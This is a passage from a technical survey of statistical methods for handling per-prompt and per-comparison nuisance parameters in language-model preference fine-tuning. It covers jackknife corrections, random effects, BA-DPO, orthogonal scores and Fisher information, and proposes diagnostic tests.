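These figures are sensitive to errors in the approximation because the jackknife multiplies the estimates before subtracting them. In the earlier example of three responses, joint estimation inflated the margins by a factor of 1.59, while the approximation gives 1.5. With 1.59, the leave-one-out jackknife would give $3 \times 1.59 - 2 \times 2 = 0.77$ times the true margin, an error of −23% instead of the −50% that the approximation predicts. Greene's simulated averages for the continuous variable, 1.16 with ten labels and 1.38 with five,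 imply a split-panel estimate of 0.94, which is somewhat worse than the approximation predicts.

Fernández-Val and Weidner tested the corrections on simulated data resembling a survey of 664 women over nine years, using a probit model with a constant for each woman and one for each year. The table shows their results for the coefficient on the number of children under three, as percentages of the true coefficient. The root-mean-square error combines bias and random scatter, and the last column shows how often a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true value.

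| Estimator | Bias | Root-mean-square error | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.9% | 17.9% | 58% |
| Analytical | 1.1% | 8.6% | 95% |
| Leave-one-out jackknife | −4.3% | 9.0% | 93% |
| Split-panel jackknife | −0.5% | 11.5% | 84% |

All three corrections helped here, but the split-panel jackknife made estimates more scattered. For the number of older children, it raised the root-mean-square error from 38.6% to 49.9%. *Two-Way Fixed-Effects Panel Quantile Regression* (2026) also finds extra scatter in small samples. The leave-one-out version's weights grow with $K$ and can magnify the terms the expansion ignores, so *Bias Correction and Inference for Panel Quantile Regression* (2026) prefers the split-panel version.

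The two halves must also be statistically alike. If a dataset lists the strongest model's response first on every prompt, splitting by position would break this condition, but a random split would not. *probitfe and logitfe* (2016), which describes software for these corrections, suggests averaging over several random splits when the observations have no natural order. Four labels can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so the average could include all three. In Fernández-Val and Weidner's simulations, though, averaging over 50 splits did not help.

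Applying the split-panel jackknife to a language model would require three training runs. Weights from separate runs are not directly comparable, so developers would have to combine the three models' implicit rewards and then train another policy to match the result. The jackknife might be worthwhile with eight or more ratings per prompt and non-logistic noise. With logistic noise, conditional likelihood is available, and Fernández-Val and Weidner advise using an estimator that is consistent at fixed $K$ whenever one exists. Most preference datasets have between one and four labels per prompt, too few for any of these corrections to be reliable. By contrast, *Identifying Latent Structures in Maternal Employment* (2020) applies the split-panel jackknife to 73 periods per person, leaving at least 36 in each half.

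When a comparison has a free offset, increasing $K$ does not help, because extra labels determine only the sum $\Delta_i + \delta_i$. The joint estimate does not approach $\theta_0$ as $K$ grows, so the expansion does not apply.

Parameters for annotators are much easier to estimate than parameters for prompts. Without ties, MultiPref has 30,847 judgments from 227 annotators, or about 136 each. *Individual and Time Effects in Nonlinear Panel Models with Large N, T* shows that a second set of constants adds its own bias, inversely proportional to the number of observations per constant. Annotator constants would therefore add a bias of order $1/136$, provided that the number of judgments per annotator does not shrink as the dataset grows.

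### Modelling how the parameters are distributed

A random-effects model replaces the separate constants with a distribution. For thumbs-up data, it might assume that the constants are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The likelihood for a prompt is then an average over that distribution,

$$\int \prod_{j=1}^{K} P\big(u_j \mid r_\theta(x,y_j) + \alpha\big)\,\frac{1}{\tau}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha - m}{\tau}\right) d\alpha,$$

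where $u_j$ is the rating of response $j$ and $\phi$ is the standard normal density. This adds only two parameters, however many prompts there are. It also works with probit noise and uses the prompts with matching ratings, which conditioning discards.

The basic version assumes that the constants are unrelated to the responses, which would be wrong if, as in the DRO example, users are more generous on easy questions with short answers. Correlated random effects relax this assumption by letting the mean of each unit's effect depend on the unit's explanatory variables. In 1978, Yair Mundlak used the averages of those variables over the unit's observations, and Chamberlain later used each observation's values separately.

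If $f(x,y)$ is the length of a response and $\bar f(x)$ is the average length of the rated responses to the prompt, Mundlak's version makes the log-odds of approval

$$\gamma f(x,y) + \kappa \bar f(x) + m + \text{random effect}.$$

When a prompt has two responses of different lengths, the difference between them determines $\gamma$, the effect of length on the reward. With only one response, $f = \bar f$ and the data determine only the sum $\gamma + \kappa$. DRO's value network can work with one response per prompt because it predicts the constant from the prompt's text instead.

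With grouped effects, developers instead assume that many prompts or annotators share the same parameter. If they know the groups in advance, for example from topic labels, the number of parameters can stay fixed as prompts accumulate. If they have to infer the groups, each prompt or annotator needs enough preference labels to be assigned to the right group.

EM-DPO, a 2026 method, applies this idea to annotators by assigning them to a few types and training a policy for each. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested their own implementation of EM-DPO on 60 simulated annotators in three equal classes. The algorithm put between 54 and 58 of them into one type. This is a single synthetic test by the developers of a competing method, but it shows that an algorithm can fail to find groups even when they exist.

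### Why one label cannot separate spread from scale

Random effects could also describe comparison offsets, with each $\delta_i$ drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. With one label per comparison, the data show only the average probability $\mathbb{E}\,\sigma(\Delta + \delta)$ at each margin.

This average is almost impossible to distinguish from an ordinary logistic curve with a smaller reward. The logistic curve $\sigma(t)$ and the normal curve $\Phi(t/1.702)$ differ by less than one percentage point everywhere, and adding independent normal variables adds their variances. Hence

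$$\mathbb{E}\,\sigma(\Delta+\delta) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{1.702^2+\tau^2}}\right) \approx \sigma(\kappa_\tau\Delta), \qquad \kappa_\tau = \frac{1.702}{\sqrt{1.702^2+\tau^2}},$$

with an error of less than two percentage points at any margin and for any $\tau$. If $\tau = 2$, then $\kappa_\tau = 0.65$. Offsets of that size with the true rewards therefore produce nearly the same labels as no offsets with every reward reduced by 35%. Plain DPO would learn the smaller rewards, as if $\beta$ were about 1.5 times its set value. In principle, the small difference in shape could reveal $\tau$, but only if the noise is exactly logistic, the offsets are exactly normal, and the reward model has no errors of its own.

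A second label on the same comparison separates the two explanations much better. Suppose the offset is 2 or −2 with equal probability and the true margin is 1.10. The first response then wins 62% of the time, just as it would with a margin of 0.50 and no offset. But two labels that share the offset agree on 75% of comparisons, compared with 53% in the case with no offset. This test still assumes that all pairs have the same true margin. A real difference between pairs that the reward model has missed would also make the labels agree more often.

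### Offsets with a few shared parameters

A more practical approach is to tie the offset to something developers can observe, such as a response's position or length, and estimate one coefficient for the whole dataset. BA-DPO, Ferrara and colleagues' method, does this for any attribute that can be computed from a response. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 otherwise. Annotator $k$ has a bias $b_k$ towards the attribute and prefers $y_1$ with probability

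$$\sigma\big(\Delta + b_k\,[\,g(x,y_1) - g(x,y_2)\,]\big).$$

BA-DPO estimates the biases together with the policy, adding them to the DPO margin during training and discarding them afterwards. If annotator identities are unavailable, it uses one bias for all annotators.

The bias has no effect when both responses have the attribute or neither does. Otherwise, a label that agrees with the bias has less influence on the policy, and one that goes against it has more.

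The labels do not determine all of BA-DPO's extra parameters, even though there are few of them. Subtracting a number $c$ from every $b_k$ and adding $c\,g(x,y)$ to the reward leaves every choice probability unchanged. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if overlapping comparisons connect the annotators, the labels identify the differences between their biases but not the average bias. For example, annotators who all like long answers produce the same labels whether long answers are better or the annotators are all biased. Adding $c\,g(x,y)$ to the reward multiplies the policy's odds of giving a response with the attribute over the same response without it by $e^{c/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 1$.

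Something other than the labels must therefore set the average bias. Ferrara and colleagues start from the reference model with every bias at zero, and in their experiments training assigns most of the shared preference to the bias parameter, so the policy keeps roughly the reference model's rate of the attribute. Developers can also choose a target rate. With $m$ separate biases, gradient descent changes their average $m$ times more slowly than when the average is its own parameter, so the policy absorbs more of the shared preference.

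To test the method with known biases, Ferrara and colleagues ended each UltraFeedback response with a signature whose first name signaled a gender and a race. They then simulated votes from 60 biased annotators, with four votes per pair. The table shows the probability that each policy signed with a woman's name or with a name associated with Black people.

| Method | Woman's name, 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 | Black-associated name, same model | Woman's name, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 | Black-associated name, same model |
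|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| BA-DPO, average plus 60 deviations | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The 60 extra deviations made almost no difference to the policy, which does not take the annotator's identity as input. But they recovered the annotators' individual biases, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 to the true values.

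The single fitted bias was also smaller than the average bias because the annotators' biases varied. For the race-coded names, one class of annotators leaned the opposite way from the others. The average bias was 1.13, but on pairs that differed only in the name, the favored side won with log-odds of 0.70, and the fitted bias was between 0.62 and 0.68.

With real annotators, the right amount of lengthening is unknown, since a longer response is sometimes better. On MultiPref, DPO lengthened responses by 96 tokens for the smaller model and 68 for the larger one, and BA-DPO removed 45–51% of the increase. A policy that has learned a length bias should predict held-out labels better when the responses differ in length, so this gap is a more useful check. For the smaller model, it was 12.6 percentage points under DPO and at most 1.9 under BA-DPO. R-DPO, an earlier length correction, removed 77–89%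 of the extra tokens but reversed the gap, which suggests that it overcorrected.

An offset cannot estimate a bias if it is always attached to the winning response, or always to the losing one, regardless of the response's position or content. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) adds a "home-field" factor $h$ to the rejected response, so that each comparison's loss is $\log(1 + h e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the chosen response's margin. Lowering $h$ always lowers this loss, so estimating $h$ by minimizing the loss would drive it to zero. A fixed $h$ above 1 acts as a target margin and inflates preferences. If we ignore the other parts of the method, $h = 2$ would turn a 75% preference into 82%. Li and colleagues did not test their method without this factor.

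### Equations free of the unwanted parameters

Stéphane Bonhomme introduced functional differencing in 2012. The method is to find a function of a unit's labels and $\theta$ that averages to zero at the true $\theta$, whatever the value of the unit's own parameter. For two thumbs-up-or-down ratings with a prompt constant and logistic noise, the function can be 1 if only $y_1$ is approved, $-e^{\Delta}$ if only $y_2$ is approved, and 0 otherwise. *Functional Differencing in Networks* (2023) shows that setting this function's average to zero gives the same condition as conditional likelihood.

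The method is more general than conditional likelihood because it does not need a sufficient statistic. According to Dano and colleagues, suitable functions exist even when each label depends on the previous one and the explanatory variables change freely. This could apply when a user's ratings in a conversation influence one another.

Panel-data corrections cannot help when the labels do not identify the margin. This happens when a prompt has a single thumbs rating and its own free constant, or when a comparison has repeated labels and its own free offset.

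Dhaene and Weidner (2023), in *Approximate Functional Differencing*, found numerically that no such function exists in a simple probit model when the effect of interest is nonzero. They instead construct approximate functions by repeating a bias correction. If the data identify $\theta$, repeating the correction without limit gives exact functional differencing.

A valid function does not always give a good estimator. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) cautions that the functions its method produces can be badly behaved, and that a simpler function designed for the particular model may work better. Training a language model this way would also be awkward, because the usual procedure makes a set of averages as close to zero as possible, and a model with billions of weights would need a very large set of them or strong restrictions on $\theta$.

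### Orthogonal scores

A less demanding approach keeps the nuisance parameter in the equation but makes the equation insensitive to small errors in it. Let $U(z;\theta,\eta)$ be a function of one unit's data $z$, the parameter of interest $\theta$ and the nuisance parameter $\eta$, whose average is zero at the true values. The function is Neyman-orthogonal if the average of its derivative with respect to $\eta$ is also zero there. A small error in $\eta$ then has only a second-order effect on the estimate of $\theta$.

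This idea underlies double machine learning, where the nuisance parameters are usually functions learned from the whole dataset. *A Neyman-Orthogonalization Approach to the Incidental Parameter Problem in Likelihood Models* (Bonhomme, Jochmans and Weidner, 2024) explains why it does not solve the incidental parameter problem. The idea works only if the second-order effect of errors in the nuisance parameters is negligible, but the error in a prompt's own parameter is of order $1/\sqrt K$ and does not shrink with more prompts.

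They illustrate this with Neyman and Scott's variance problem, where the usual equation for the variance is already orthogonal to the means. Analysts normally combine orthogonality with sample splitting, estimating the nuisance parameter on one part of the data and evaluating the equation on another. With two measurements per unit, they would use one as the estimate of the mean and take the squared deviation of the other from it. The average result is $2v$, twice the true variance, whereas the original estimator gave half the true variance.

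Bonhomme and colleagues therefore construct equations that are orthogonal to order $q$, so the first $q$ derivatives with respect to the nuisance parameter average zero. They regress the original equation on functions built from the derivatives of the likelihood and keep the residual. In the variance problem, second-order orthogonality removes the means completely and gives the familiar estimator that divides by $N(K-1)$.

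In general, $N$ must be small relative to $K^q$. With 64,000 prompts and $K = 4$, $q = 8$ would not be enough, since $4^8$ is only 65,536. Binary labels also limit the order, because $K$ labels have only $2^K$ possible combinations. In a standard binary model, the construction therefore works up to order $2^K - 1$ at most, which is 3 for two labels and 1 for one, both far too low for a preference dataset. Four labels allow an order of up to 15, but the analyst would have to divide those labels between estimating the prompt's constant and evaluating the equation.

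The method can also handle overlapping parameters. Bonhomme and colleagues apply it to economists who write papers together, where each researcher has a productivity parameter but few papers. They find that coauthors' contributions complement each other and that pairing researchers at random would lower the average quality of their papers. *Debiased Machine Learning for Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) shows that functional differencing is a special case of a more general orthogonal approach.

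### Doubly robust alignment

Orthogonal methods have reached language models, but with nuisance functions that all prompts share. The doubly robust method of Xu and colleagues estimates the probability that annotators would prefer a policy's response to one from the reference model. It uses a preference model $\hat g$ and an estimate of the reference policy. For one comparison, with $Z = 1$ if annotators chose the first response, it calculates

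$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_a)\big] + \frac12\left[\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]\big(Z - \hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big).$$

The first term is the preference model's prediction, and the second corrects it using the actual label. The correction averages zero if the preference model is right, and it removes the preference model's error on average if the reference policy is right. For example, suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B equal probability, annotators prefer A to B 75% of the time, and the new policy always answers A. The true win rate is 62.5%, because half of the opposing responses are also A. A preference model that always predicts 50% would be 12.5 points too low, and the second term adds that amount back on average.

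This method works with one label per comparison because it estimates an average win rate instead of separate margins, so it estimates a different quantity from DPO. Biases that annotators share remain, since the method estimates what annotators would choose. It also requires knowing how the responses were generated, which is difficult for a dataset like UltraFeedback with 17 source models. The probability ratios can become extreme for long responses, so Xu and colleagues cap them, which can bring back some bias. They report better and more robust performance than existing methods.

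Frauen and colleagues describe related work that uses annotators' response times or instrumental variables (outside sources of variation that help separate causes from correlations). Kallus's local-averaging estimator is another orthogonal method for preference fine-tuning, and its nuisance function is a shared response curve.

The table summarizes what each remedy would require. "None known" refers to uses with incidental parameters in preference fine-tuning.

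| Remedy | Labels needed | Main assumption | Use with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical correction | Roughly eight or more per prompt | More labels per prompt would identify $\theta$ | None known |
| Jackknife | Roughly eight or more per prompt | As above, and the subsets of labels are alike | None known |
| Random effects | At least two per prompt, or two per comparison for offsets | The effects have a known type of distribution and are unrelated to the responses | None known for prompts or comparisons |
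| Correlated random effects | At least two different responses per prompt | The model describes correctly how the effects depend on the responses | None known; DRO's value network is similar |
| Grouped effects | One per prompt if the groups are known, many if not | Members of a group share the same effect | EM-DPO, for types of annotator |
| Shared offset | One per comparison | The bias depends on a declared attribute, and developers choose its average level | BA-DPO, from Ferrara and colleagues |
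| Functional differencing | At least two per prompt, depending on the model | A suitable function exists | Only the pairwise loss, which is a special case |
| Higher-order orthogonal scores | More than most preference datasets have | The full likelihood is known | None known |
| Doubly robust estimation | One per comparison | Either the preference model or the reference policy is correct | The method of Xu and colleagues |

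## How much preference signal the extra parameters absorb

Developers with a fixed dataset need to know both whether an estimate is consistent and how much the labels still reveal about the policy after training has fitted the extra parameters. Fisher information measures how much they reveal. It is the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood at the true parameters, and in large samples its inverse is the variance of an efficient estimate.

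### The information left after fitting

Let $I_{\theta\theta}$ be the information about $\theta$ when the nuisance parameters $\delta$ are known, $I_{\delta\delta}$ the information about $\delta$, and $I_{\theta\delta}$ the overlap between the two. The information about $\theta$ that remains after fitting $\delta$ is

$$I_{\theta\theta} - I_{\theta\delta}\,I_{\delta\delta}^{-1}\,I_{\delta\theta}.$$

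*A Fresh Approach to Forecasting in Astroparticle Physics and Dark Matter Searches* (2017) calls this the profiled Fisher information. The loss is greatest when changing $\theta$ and changing $\delta$ have the same effect on the predicted data. *Local Information Operators for Spatial Identifiability in Distributed-Parameter Inverse Problems* (2026) gives an engineering example in which sensors may not distinguish structural damage from an unknown load.

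A binary label with probability $p$ contributes curvature $h = p(1-p)$ to its own log-odds, which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.09 at 90%. The rest is substitution. Take first a prompt with $K$ thumbs-up-or-down ratings and a free constant. If $g_j$ is the gradient of response $j$'s reward with respect to $\theta$, the remaining information is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} h_j\,(g_j - \bar g)(g_j - \bar g)^\top, \qquad \bar g = \frac{\sum_j h_j g_j}{\sum_j h_j}.$$

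With a free constant for each prompt, only differences between responses to the same prompt inform the estimate, so a prompt with one rated response contributes nothing. If 90% of the variance in response length is between prompts and 10% is within them, and the curvatures are equal, free constants leave about 5% of the information about the effect of length with $K = 2$ responses per prompt, and 7.5% with $K = 4$, compared with a single constant for all prompts. Pairwise comparisons discard the same between-prompt differences, which could reflect users' generosity as easily as the quality of the responses.

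With two ratings at even odds, this formula gives $h/2 = 1/8$ per prompt. The conditional likelihood keeps the same amount, since half of all prompts have exactly one approval and each of those contributes 1/4. Joint estimation still doubles the margin, but the formula doesn't reflect this because it measures precision, not bias.

For a free offset on a comparison, let $g$ be the gradient of the margin. The terms are $I_{\theta\theta} = h\,gg^\top$, $I_{\theta\delta} = h\,g$ and $I_{\delta\delta} = h$, so the remaining information is

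$$h\,gg^\top - (h\,g)\,\frac{1}{h}\,(h\,g^\top) = 0.$$

If the two responses have separate offsets, $I_{\delta\delta}$ has no inverse. Using a pseudoinverse also gives zero, and *Operational quantum estimation theory for neutrino oscillations* (2026) points out that a pseudoinverse cannot by itself make an unidentified model identifiable.

A squared penalty $\delta^2/(2\tau^2)$ restores some information. It adds its own curvature, $1/\tau^2$, to $I_{\delta\delta}$, and the factor multiplying $gg^\top$ becomes

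$$h - \frac{h^2}{h + 1/\tau^2} = \frac{h}{1+\tau^2 h}.$$

Here $\tau$ is roughly the size of offset that the penalty tolerates. The table shows the share of a comparison's information that survives.

| True preference | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 2$ | $\tau = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 84% | 57% | 18% |
| 90% | 92% | 74% | 31% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 80% |

At $\tau = 2$, the penalized offset removes half of the information from an evenly balanced comparison. The inverse of the remaining information is $1/h + \tau^2$, so the offset acts like extra noise with variance $\tau^2$ in the margin. Close comparisons lose the largest share because their labels are the most informative without an offset, with $1/h$ equal to 4 at even odds and 11 at 90%. Repeated labels that share an offset cannot average this noise away, so the information from one comparison never exceeds $1/\tau^2$,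 however many annotators judge it. At $\tau = 2$, that limit equals the information from a single evenly balanced label without an offset.

The accompanying bias is fairly small. With one label per comparison, a flexible policy and $\tau = 2$, numerical solutions show that the estimate converges to 78% when the true preference is 75%, and to 92% when it is 90%.

Under an absolute-value penalty like R3M's, a comparison with a nonzero shift contributes a constant gradient with respect to the margin, so it adds no curvature to the loss.

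### One variable per training example in image classification

Hu, Li and Yu (2019) made the best case for such variables in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*. They fit each label $\tilde y_i$ with $f_\theta(x_i) + \lambda b_i$, where $f_\theta$ is a neural network and $b_i$ is a free variable for that example. Every $b_i$ starts at zero and is discarded after training. The variables can make up any difference between the network's output and the label, so the squared loss can reach zero at every $\theta$, but gradient descent still reaches a definite solution.

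To see why, suppose the network is wide enough that its output is nearly linear in its weights throughout training. Let $\phi_i$ be the gradient of the output for example $i$ at the starting weights $\theta_0$, and let $e_i = f_\theta(x_i) + \lambda b_i - \tilde y_i$ be the current error. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $b_i$ by $-\eta\lambda e_i$ and $\theta$ by $-\eta\sum_i e_i\phi_i$. The two changes stay in proportion, so at every step

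$$\theta - \theta_0 = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i b_i\,\phi_i.$$

Substituting this into the step for $\theta$ eliminates the variables:

$$-\eta\Big[\sum_i \big(f_\theta(x_i) - \tilde y_i\big)\phi_i + \lambda^2(\theta - \theta_0)\Big].$$

This is gradient descent on the ordinary squared loss plus the penalty $\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, which discourages large weight changes. The result is kernel ridge regression, where the kernel measures the similarity of two examples by the dot product of their gradients.

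Hu and colleagues use this equivalence to bound the error on correctly labelled data. If each binary label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon < \tfrac12$, the error rate is at most about

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sqrt{\frac{y^\top G^{-1}y}{n}} + \frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\,O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt\varepsilon}{\lambda}\right),$$

plus terms that vanish as the number of examples $n$ grows. Here $y$ contains the correct labels and $G$ the similarities between examples. The quantity $y^\top G^{-1}y$ is small when similar examples have similar correct labels. If it stays bounded, letting $\lambda$ grow slowly with $n$ drives the error to zero.

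On two classes of handwritten digits, with a wide two-layer network, the variables and the explicit penalty gave essentially the same error, as the theorem predicts. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, for a standard 34-layer network trained with squared loss.

| Method | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stopped at the best validation epoch | 93.9% | 90.0% | 85.9% | 78.7% |
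| One variable per example, last epoch | 94.3% | 92.3% | 88.9% | 83.9% |

Hu and colleagues say that this network is probably outside the near-linear regime, so their theory does not explain these results.

*Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single variable with a difference of squares, $u_i^2 - v_i^2$, for each class. Gradient descent on these squared terms, started from tiny values, behaves like an absolute-value penalty and leaves most of the corrections near zero. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 82.7% for ordinary training.

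They prove exact recovery in a linear model if $k^2 r < N/(4\mu)$, where $k$ is the number of wrong labels among $N$, $r$ is the rank of the matrix of gradients, and $\mu \geq 1$ measures how concentrated that matrix is on a few examples. Even with $r = \mu = 1$, this condition allows at most 126 wrong labels in a dataset of 64,000 examples, or 0.2%, and the permitted share falls as the dataset grows. The condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but the share it permits is far below the 40% in the experiment.

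### When the extra input explains the label too well

*When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest demonstration of absorbed signal. It studies networks that receive extra information only during training, such as how long an annotator took. One method, TRAM, comes from *Transfer and Marginalize* (2022) and attaches two output layers to the same image features. Only the layer that receives the extra information updates the features, and the other layer makes the predictions after training. The table shows TRAM's accuracy on two image datasets with many wrong labels.

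| Extra information during training | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 55.0% | 80.6% |
| Details of the annotation process | 64.9% | 80.5% |
| The same details and a random vector unique to each example | 66.8% | 83.9% |
| The training label itself | 38.3% | 48.9% |
| The training label, only where it is wrong | 67.8% | 89.3% |

When the extra information included every label, the output layer that received it quickly fitted all the examples, and training barely improved the image features. Results were best when the extra information included only the wrong labels. The random vectors also helped, because a network can use them to memorize individual labels but not to learn patterns shared by many examples.

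Unpenalized comparison offsets can fit every label, right or wrong, so they can cause the damage described in the fourth row. Whether they do depends on how quickly they are fitted relative to the policy.

### Which conditions preference fine-tuning meets

Hu and colleagues' theory requires the network's output to start near zero. DPO meets this condition exactly, because the policy starts as the reference model, so every implicit margin is initially zero. Near-linearity is less certain, though it is more plausible for a short run of fine-tuning than for training from scratch. Developers could check it by comparing actual changes in log probability with those predicted from the initial gradients.

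The theorem also requires squared loss, which IPO uses. For a pair whose first response annotators prefer with probability $p$, IPO's margin settles at $2p-1$ times the target. The equivalence fails under DPO's logistic loss. $b_i$ and $\theta - \theta_0$ remain proportional, but the variables can fit every label, so the loss has no finite minimum and the result depends on when training stops. Hu and colleagues found that cross-entropy worked about as well as squared loss in practice, but they trained for many epochs, while preference fine-tuning often uses one to three. With separate offsets and a single pass, a label's offset never affects the policy.

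The noise condition is the most important difference. A version of the theorem for numerical labels allows any noise that averages zero, even if its distribution varies between examples. Ordinary disagreement between annotators meets this condition if the target is the average label. But the method then estimates the average of the labels it receives, so random flips still pull its estimates towards 50%. The extra variables keep the network from memorizing individual labels, but they don't correct the average. This is enough to choose the right class but not to recover a margin. Liu and colleagues' exact recovery result is further from the preference setting because it assumes that most labels contain no noise.

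Where the equivalence holds, a penalty on distance from the reference model's weights would provide everything the variables do, so developers could use it and avoid the incidental parameters.

### Preferences most at risk

Ridge regression shows why rare preferences suffer. Suppose a preference depends on a feature that has the value 1 in $n$ comparisons and 0 elsewhere, and is unrelated to the other features. The penalty multiplies its estimated effect by

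$$\frac{n}{n+\lambda^2}.$$

With $\lambda^2 = 100$, a preference that appears in 10,000 comparisons keeps 99% of its strength, one that appears in 100 keeps half, and one that appears in 10 keeps 9%, with the offsets absorbing the rest.

When a preference reverses on one kind of prompt, the policy can lose nearly all of the reversed preference. Suppose labels favor the longer response by one unit in 9,900 comparisons and the shorter one by one unit in 100 comparisons about medication doses. The model has a general length effect and an adjustment for dosage questions. With $\lambda^2 = 100$, the general effect is 0.98 and the adjustment is −0.99, so the policy is almost indifferent to length on dosage questions. This error doesn't show up in the training loss, because the offsets make up the difference on all 100 comparisons.

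*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) reaches a related conclusion about methods without free offsets. It proves that loss correction, the approach rDPO applies to preferences, very probably helps on examples that appear often, but on rare examples has a substantial chance of doing worse than memorizing the noisy labels. A rare example has only a few labels, and most of them may be wrong. If 30% of labels are flipped, the majority of three labels is wrong 22% of the time.

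With only one label per comparison, a method cannot distinguish a minority view from a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied datasets with several labels per comparison and found substantial disagreement in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. They classified samples of these disagreements, allowing more than one cause for each. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. They attribute most of the disagreement to individual taste rather than annotator error. A method that treats contrary labels as mistakes would therefore remove many real preferences.

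Plain DPO does not protect minority preferences either. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) trained two small models on conflicting opinions and found that margins for minority preferences stayed negative and kept falling while those for majority preferences rose. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) provides some evidence on whether extra parameters make this worse, although it tested systematic label errors, which pose a similar problem. When it flipped HH-RLHF labels according to response length, Dr.DPO, a method that models label noise, performed worse than plain DPO at flip rates of 20% and above.

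### Tests on simulated and real labels

Developers can know the true margins only in a simulation. They can take an existing reward model as the truth, draw Bradley-Terry labels from it, and train on 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 prompts with $K$ fixed. They can then regress the policy's margins on the true ones for held-out prompts. A slope that approaches 1 as the number of prompts grows suggests consistency, while one that approaches another value indicates bias. Each fourfold increase in prompts should halve the random error, which makes it easy to distinguish from bias. A slope that changes with the offsets' learning rate or starting values suggests that the data do not identify the scale.

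*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a suitable paired design, though without incidental parameters. It sampled 300,000 Bradley-Terry labels, 33.6% of which differed from their noiseless versions. The initial model, comparison order and evaluation data were the same in both conditions.

On real data, developers should evaluate the policy with every extra parameter set to zero, since they will release that model. Suppose the average training loss is 0.10 with the offsets and 0.55 without them. The loss at the start of DPO is $\log 2$, or 0.69, so the offsets account for $0.45/0.59$, or 76%, of the improvement. This share includes noise as well as signal. To check whether the policy has lost preference signal, developers would compare its held-out accuracy with plain DPO's, separately for common topics, rare topics, and comparisons on which annotators split. Ortiz-Jimenez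 and colleagues made the equivalent check for images by measuring the two output layers separately.

Developers can test how much the offsets fit without any preference signal by randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in half of the comparisons and training again. If the training loss with offsets falls as far as it did on the real labels, a good fit to the real labels is no evidence that the model has learned preferences. If the fitted offsets also have the same distribution as they did on the real labels, their size is little help in identifying which real labels are wrong.

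In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a related control on preference data. They trained models on human-written responses weighted by popularity, which worsened the models' fit to unseen human responses but improved their fit to human preferences. When they reassigned the same weights at random among the responses to each prompt, the loss was at least as large and the gain disappeared. The loss therefore came from unequal weighting, and only the gain came from the preferences. The weights were fixed in advance, so the experiment does not test fitted offsets, but the same control would suit reliability weights.

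Regressing the fitted offsets on length, topic and annotator can show whether they vary systematically with any of these. The offsets should be signed relative to a fixed order of the two responses, because those signed relative to the chosen response are positive almost by construction. With 20,000 comparisons, even a correlation of 0.02 would be nearly three standard errors from zero, so the size of a correlation matters more than its statistical significance. If length predicts the offsets well on held-out comparisons, they have a systematic component, which could be a bias or a real preference. Giving length one shared coefficient, as BA-DPO does, at least makes explicit which of the two is assumed.

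### Repeat labels

Repeat labels from the same annotators can separate stable disagreement from random choice. Suppose annotators split 70–30 on a comparison. Two different annotators disagree 42% of the time, whether each has a firm view or each chooses at random with those probabilities. When the same people label the comparison again, they contradict themselves 42% of the time if they choose at random and never if their views are firm.

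Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that when labels are coded as 1 and −1, the variance between annotators' average choices is twice the gap between how often different annotators disagree and how often one annotator's repeated labels disagree. Developers cannot estimate this variance from anonymous single labels, however many they collect. The paper also shows that developers can learn how many annotators had no preference only if annotators can abstain. It tests the method only on synthetic data.

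Some projects have asked real annotators to repeat their judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. When their first preference was slight, they repeated it 58.6% of the time (17 of 29). If the two choices were independent, these rates would correspond to choosing the favored response about 80% and 71% of the time. A free offset fitted to one such label would mostly reflect chance.

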